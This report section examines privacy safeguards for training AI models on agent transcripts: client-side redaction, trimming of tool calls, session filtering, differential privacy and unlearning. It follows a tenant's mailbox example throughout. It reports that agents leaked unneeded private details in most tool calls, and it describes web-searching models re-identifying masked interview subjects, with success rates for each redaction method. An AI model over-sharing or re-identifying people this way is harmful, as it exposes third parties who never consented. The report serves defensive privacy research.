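OpenAI also uses real conversations to look for problems after release. It uses AI judges to find chats in which the user's mood worsened, and these chats are about twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour. OpenAI says it uses mood only to guide the search, not as a training goal, which avoids repeating the mistake with GPT-4o. But this method would rarely find over-collection, because the tenant's mood is unlikely to worsen when the agent reads the neighbour's note.

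None of these safety uses requires training a model on the conversations. A developer could keep a limited sample for testing and exclude it from training, although OpenAI draws on data from the same users for both. Public data can also partly replace users' conversations. When OpenAI repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents such tests as a way for governments and independent researchers to study how models behave in realistic conditions.

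Agents are harder to test this way because their behaviour depends on what their tools return. OpenAI used 120,000 coding sessions from its own employees and had another model imitate the tools. At first, a model could usually tell the simulated sessions from real ones. They became almost indistinguishable only after OpenAI gave the imitating model the original session, the code repository, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to connected services. To test a mailbox agent as realistically, a developer might have to keep the landlord's emails and the neighbour's note, even if it never trained on them.

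## Tests of filtering, redaction and privacy-preserving training

Software on the tenant's laptop can change a transcript before the developer receives it, although the developer may want to keep the landlord's emails for realistic tests. The developer can later filter the transcript, change how it trains a model on it, or try to remove information from the trained model. Researchers have tested safeguards at all of these stages, mostly on invented data and small models.

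### Hiding details before the transcript leaves the laptop

SlotGuard, which Xia and Park developed in their study of local details in transcripts, runs on the user's computer, between the agent program and the developer's servers. Its designers assume that the developer runs the model correctly but may keep whatever it receives, and that the user's own machine is secure. SlotGuard works in four steps:

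1. Rules search prompts and tool outputs for file paths, email addresses, host names, passwords and access keys. An optional small model on the laptop suggests sensitive names that have no fixed format, and SlotGuard accepts a suggestion only if that exact text is in the input.
2. SlotGuard replaces each private path or address with a label that preserves its type. The path to "layoff_bob" becomes a label for the main folder, the word "legal", and a label for a sensitive document ending in ".pdf". Passwords and keys become fake ones in the same format, because a model may take a plain label to mean that the password is missing.
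3. A table records the replacements for the rest of the session, with links to other forms of the same value, such as a key that appears in two halves.
4. When the model requests a tool call that uses a label, SlotGuard checks the label against the table and restores the real value on the laptop.

Xia and Park tested SlotGuard on sessions with 9,229 invented file paths, and it removed all 20,814 sensitive characters exposed in the original transcripts. They also planted 852 passwords and keys, and SlotGuard leaked none of them. Simpler replacement methods leaked 23.5 percent, mainly because some of the passwords and keys appeared in pieces.

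The table shows the percentage of 200 short tasks that the models completed. Generic and typed labels both hide the original item, but only typed labels show its category.

| Model | Original transcript | Generic labels | Typed labels | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 38.5 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 2.5 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.5 | 2.5 | 31.5 | 93.5 |

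The perfect privacy scores cover only details that the researchers had planted and marked. On a separate set of 30 filenames, the rules alone found 40 percent of the sensitive ones. The rules and the small model together found all of them, with some false alarms. Xia and Park did not test whether a capable attacker could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text.

In the tenant's session, SlotGuard could hide the landlord's email address and the name of the flatmate's phone, and put the address back when the agent sends the letter. The neighbour's asthma is harder to hide because the model needs it to make the argument. SlotGuard's main advantage is that it protects against storage and leaks as well as training, without the developer's help. But the landlord and the neighbour cannot install it themselves, so they rely on the tenant to do it.

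### Trimming what the agent sends to other tools

Agents also put personal details into their requests to outside services. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday tasks and found unnecessary private details in 81 to 88 percent of their tool calls. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced this to between 36 and 76 percent. In one example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the hospital's name and full address to a weather service that needs only the city.

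ToolMinimize intercepts such a call before it reaches the service. It identifies the private details, calculates a privacy cost, and checks the tool's description of its inputs to decide which details are necessary. It then deletes the others, makes them less specific, shortens them or substitutes invented values. The privacy cost of a call is

$$PC = \sum_j S(p_j)\,E\,N(p_j)$$

Here $S$ is the sensitivity of detail $p_j$, from 1 to 4. $E$ ranges from 0.2 for a tool on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data protection contract. $N$ is 1 if the tool doesn't need the detail and 0 otherwise. In the weather request, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. After ToolMinimize replaces them with "New York, NY", the total is 0.

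Across 307 calls from the three models, ToolMinimize cut the privacy cost by 81.2 to 92.0 percent. This measure includes only the details that ToolMinimize detects. Its standard detector found 43.5 percent of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and an optional language tool raised this to 73.9 percent. Every rewritten call was still valid, but only 16 of the 20 tasks that Li and Xu ran from start to finish gave an equivalent result. The other four were map requests that had lost a necessary address.

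ToolMinimize is designed to protect users from the companies that run outside tools, and Li and Xu exclude malicious model providers and memorization from its aims. It changes a request only after the model has written the full version, which the developer may keep. It also does nothing about what tools return, such as the neighbour's note. Because it removes identifiers from search queries, it could even be counterproductive in a mailbox, where the landlord's address keeps the tenant's search narrow.

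### Filtering real sessions before training

Peng and colleagues describe their filters for real sessions in unusual detail. They say they collected the sessions for TrajLong, their training method, with the users' knowledge and authorization. Before training, the researchers apply three kinds of privacy filter:

- **De-identification.** Software replaces names, email addresses, phone numbers, identity and payment card numbers, passwords and similar details with realistic fake ones. It searches tool output as well as messages, and uses the same replacement throughout a session.
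- **Exclusion of company material.** The researchers discard a whole session if it contains prominent company identifiers or involves internal documents.
- **Screening by meaning.** A language model checks whether the task involves sensitive personal information or a confidential company project. If so, the researchers discard the whole session.

De-identification would replace the landlord's name and phone number. The screening should discard the tenant's whole session because it includes the neighbour's diagnosis. Discarding the session would protect the neighbour better than masking the note, because it would also remove the letter that quotes the note.

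It is hard to tell how well the filters work in practice. Peng and colleagues report about 286,000 training records in their cleaned code and search collections, but their description of the cleaning does not include the number of sessions each filter removed. Their main experiments measure performance, not leakage.

Missed details matter more here because TrajLong trains the model to predict every token, including tool output. One of its exercises also has the model reproduce a passage from a tool output exactly. OpenAI found that models mostly learn to copy codes they can see, but that finding is less reassuring for TrajLong, which also trains the model on the passage where such a detail first appears.

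### Why the landlord may be identifiable without a name

Even after masking, other residents could probably recognise the landlord from the remarks about a divorce and a sale. A stranger might too, if the emails also mentioned a top-floor flat in a converted mill. The stranger could look for the flat in property listings and, where land registers are public, find the owner's name.

AI agents can do this kind of search. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used public information about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit to generate 822 interviews about work. After direct identifiers were removed, AI models were asked to name the speakers. The best models, which could search the web, named 47 to 48 percent of them correctly.

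The researchers then tested several ways of hiding people's identities, using 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. The table shows the average success rate across 12 model configurations.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Speakers identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| The same, followed by paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
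| Redacting passages that a model trained on earlier attacks marked as revealing | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing personal details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After standard masking, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3 percent of these interviews. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job with a project and its dates. Replacing real details with false ones worked better, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. In the tenant's session, a filter could change the divorce to a job abroad, but it would have to make the same change in fourteen emails and the letter.

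These rates probably overstate the risk for most people, because everyone in the test had a public presence online. Wen and Li found 43 likely matches (3.4 percent) in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, but could not confirm them. People with distinctive public work are easier to find. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes using a model with web search to identify scientists from the same collection. According to Wen and Li, the model identified 6 of the 24 scientists who had mentioned specific research projects.

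The tests also assume the attacker has the transcript. Someone who can only use the trained model would first have to get it to reproduce the landlord's story. But if a masked transcript leaked from a developer's servers, as the ChatGPT images did, an attacker could start searching immediately.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy doesn't require anyone to recognise names or revealing phrases. It limits how much any one part of the training data can affect the finished model. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, give the standard definition. Let $M$ be a training method that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ only in one unit of data, such as one user's sessions. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible outcome $O$,

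$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection. Under pure differential privacy, where $\delta$ is zero, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 means that including one user's sessions can make any outcome at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely.

The usual privacy-preserving training method is DP-SGD. For each example in a batch, it calculates the change the example would make to the model's weights, and shrinks that change if it exceeds a fixed limit. It then averages the changes, adds random noise and updates the model. The limit keeps any one example from having a large effect, and the noise helps hide the effect that remains.

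The guarantee depends on what counts as one unit. A developer of agents would naturally choose the account, but the landlord's phone number may be in the sessions of ten tenants with ten accounts. Removing all ten from the dataset takes ten steps, and each step can change the probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. For $k$ accounts, the combined limit is

$$(e^{\varepsilon})^k = e^{k\varepsilon}$$

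Suppose a model not trained on the landlord's number has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it. With $\varepsilon = 2$ for each account, the guarantee allows the following:

| Accounts containing the number | Combined $\varepsilon$ | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 in a billion |
| 2 | 4 | 55 in a billion |
| 5 | 10 | 22 in a million |
| 10 | 20 | 49 percent |

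For ten accounts, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. These limits describe the worst case and don't predict what a model will do. In practice, developers usually allow a small positive $\delta$, which also grows with the number of accounts.

Common facts get less protection, even when they come from a single account. If a model would guess "asthma" 10 percent of the time without training on the neighbour's note, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 allows that to rise to up to 74 percent with the note included.

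*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) gives an example of the same weakness, in which several family members separately discuss one relative's illness. To guarantee protection for each person, a developer would need to label every example with everyone it concerns.

Ganesh and colleagues propose a partial solution for emails. They attribute each message to its sender and all its recipients, then select a subset in which nobody appears in more than a fixed number of messages. With a limit of one, the developer would keep only one of the landlord's messages. This restores the protection but discards many messages from people who write a lot of email. The method also requires knowing who is involved in each message. The landlord's address is in the email header, but no header field links the neighbour to a remark about asthma in someone else's message.

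### What differential privacy achieves and costs

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with $\varepsilon$ at most 2.0, and does not cover a whole person or document. Google could include a document up to seven times, and it counted repeated sequences as separate units. A landlord whose emails appeared in many sequences would have much weaker protection than the guarantee provides for a single sequence.

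Google tested VaultGemma, a model trained with differential privacy, by giving it the beginnings of about a million training passages, and detected no memorization. All of Google's earlier Gemma models, which were trained without differential privacy, had memorized some text. The main drawback was weaker performance. VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent on a trivia test, compared with 39.8 percent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Google compares its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Good results also required very large batches of about 518,000 sequences each.

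In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on data that included email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text that preceded each of these details. Without differential privacy, Gemma 2 2B reproduced 46.9 percent of the details that appeared five times and 88.1 percent of those that appeared ten times. With differential privacy and an $\varepsilon$ of 5, the four models reproduced none in 9,600 attempts.

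This result is much better than the guarantee alone would ensure. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 for each example, the combined value for 50 copies is 250, which rules out almost nothing. But Noor and colleagues caution that stronger attacks or larger models might still reveal something. They tried the most probable answer and ten random ones for each detail, while an attacker could try thousands.

The private models also learned less in general. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2 1B's score fell from 78.8 to 47.4 percent and Gemma 2 2B's from 86.5 to 73.8 percent. Limiting the effect of each example without adding noise barely reduced performance, but Llama still reproduced every detail that appeared 50 times in its training data.

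Differential privacy also protects only the data used in the training stage where it is applied. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without it, the model reproduced 45.8 percent of the details that appeared 50 times. Private fine-tuning does not erase what a model memorized earlier, so a developer would need to protect every stage that uses transcripts.

### Removing someone from a finished model

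If the landlord successfully exercises the right to erasure, the most reliable way to remove the emails' effect on a finished model is to retrain it without them, but doing this for each request is too expensive. Unlearning methods try to approximate that result by adjusting the existing model. One simple method reverses the usual training objective, making the model less likely to produce the landlord's phone number after the text that preceded it. Developers often combine this with training on other text so that the model stays useful.

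In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 such methods on Enron emails and on facts about invented authors. They tried to recover the deleted details first by asking the models directly, then by adding examples to the prompt, and finally by fine-tuning the models. Most methods mainly changed the last layers of the model and left much of the information in earlier ones, where fine-tuning could recover it. The researchers' own improved methods did better, but fine-tuning still recovered 30 to 32 percent of the details.

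This matters most for models that anyone can download, although some developers also let customers fine-tune models on the developer's servers. If only the developer can fine-tune a chatbot, it may be enough for the landlord that the chatbot doesn't reveal the information when asked directly, at least until the developer trains the model again.

The developer also has to know what to remove. Chen and colleagues consider it practically impossible to find every private detail in a very large training set, so they gave the unlearning methods only part of the data to be forgotten. Unlearning did spread to other details, but whether two Enron employees had emailed each other didn't predict whether removing one person's details would affect the other's. The landlord therefore can't assume that removing one email will also remove what the plumber wrote about them.

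An output filter is quicker because it needs no retraining and can take effect immediately. The developer adds the landlord's phone number to a list and blocks any reply that contains it. However, the number stays in the model's weights, and the developer has to keep a copy of it, or a coded version, to recognise it. The filter could also get in the way if the tenant asks an agent to call the landlord.

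Filters catch numbers more reliably than identifying details in a story. Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, though they did not test filters. In 58 percent of the cases where the models withheld a name, they still described the person in detail, including their occupation or employer. Similarly, a filter that blocked only the landlord's name could let through a description of them as the owner who is divorcing and selling the flat in the converted mill.

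### Leaving connector content out of training

A developer can avoid many of these problems by not training on anything a connector returns. The table compares this option with the other safeguards.

| Safeguard | What someone has to recognise | What can remain even if it works as designed |
|---|---|---|
| SlotGuard | Private values in the transcript | Facts the model needs, such as the asthma |
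| TrajLong's filters | Identifiers, company material and sensitive subjects | Revealing descriptions in sessions that pass |
| Differential privacy | Everyone an example concerns, if the guarantee is to cover each person | A small effect on the model, and the stored transcripts |
| Unlearning | Every passage about the person who asks | Traces that further training can recover |
| No training on connector content | Which tool returned the text | Quotes and summaries in the agent's replies, and the stored transcripts |

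The exclusion must also cover the agent's replies, because a letter that quotes the neighbour's note could still teach the model the diagnosis. Dropping every session that used a mailbox or shared drive would be safer, but the developer would also lose the tenant's corrections.

No one appears to have measured how much this would reduce a mailbox agent's performance. TrajLong gives a rough idea of the effect on coding. A model with 14 billion parameters solved 54.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, after training first on TrajLong's data and then on examples of good answers. With only the second stage, it solved 42.1 percent. But the first stage also included three times as much ordinary text as agent sessions, so the sessions may account for only part of the difference.

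Loss masking, a less drastic option, reduced performance much less. When Peng and colleagues trained on the original sessions, the model solved 53.6 percent of the problems. When they excluded tool output and users' messages from the loss, it solved 53.2 percent and also did worse on five of the six other tests. However, masking keeps the emails as context, so it does not fully exclude them.

A developer that drops these sessions can still train on sessions that don't use connectors and on sessions where agents work in simulated mailboxes, though the simulated correspondents may be less realistic than real people.
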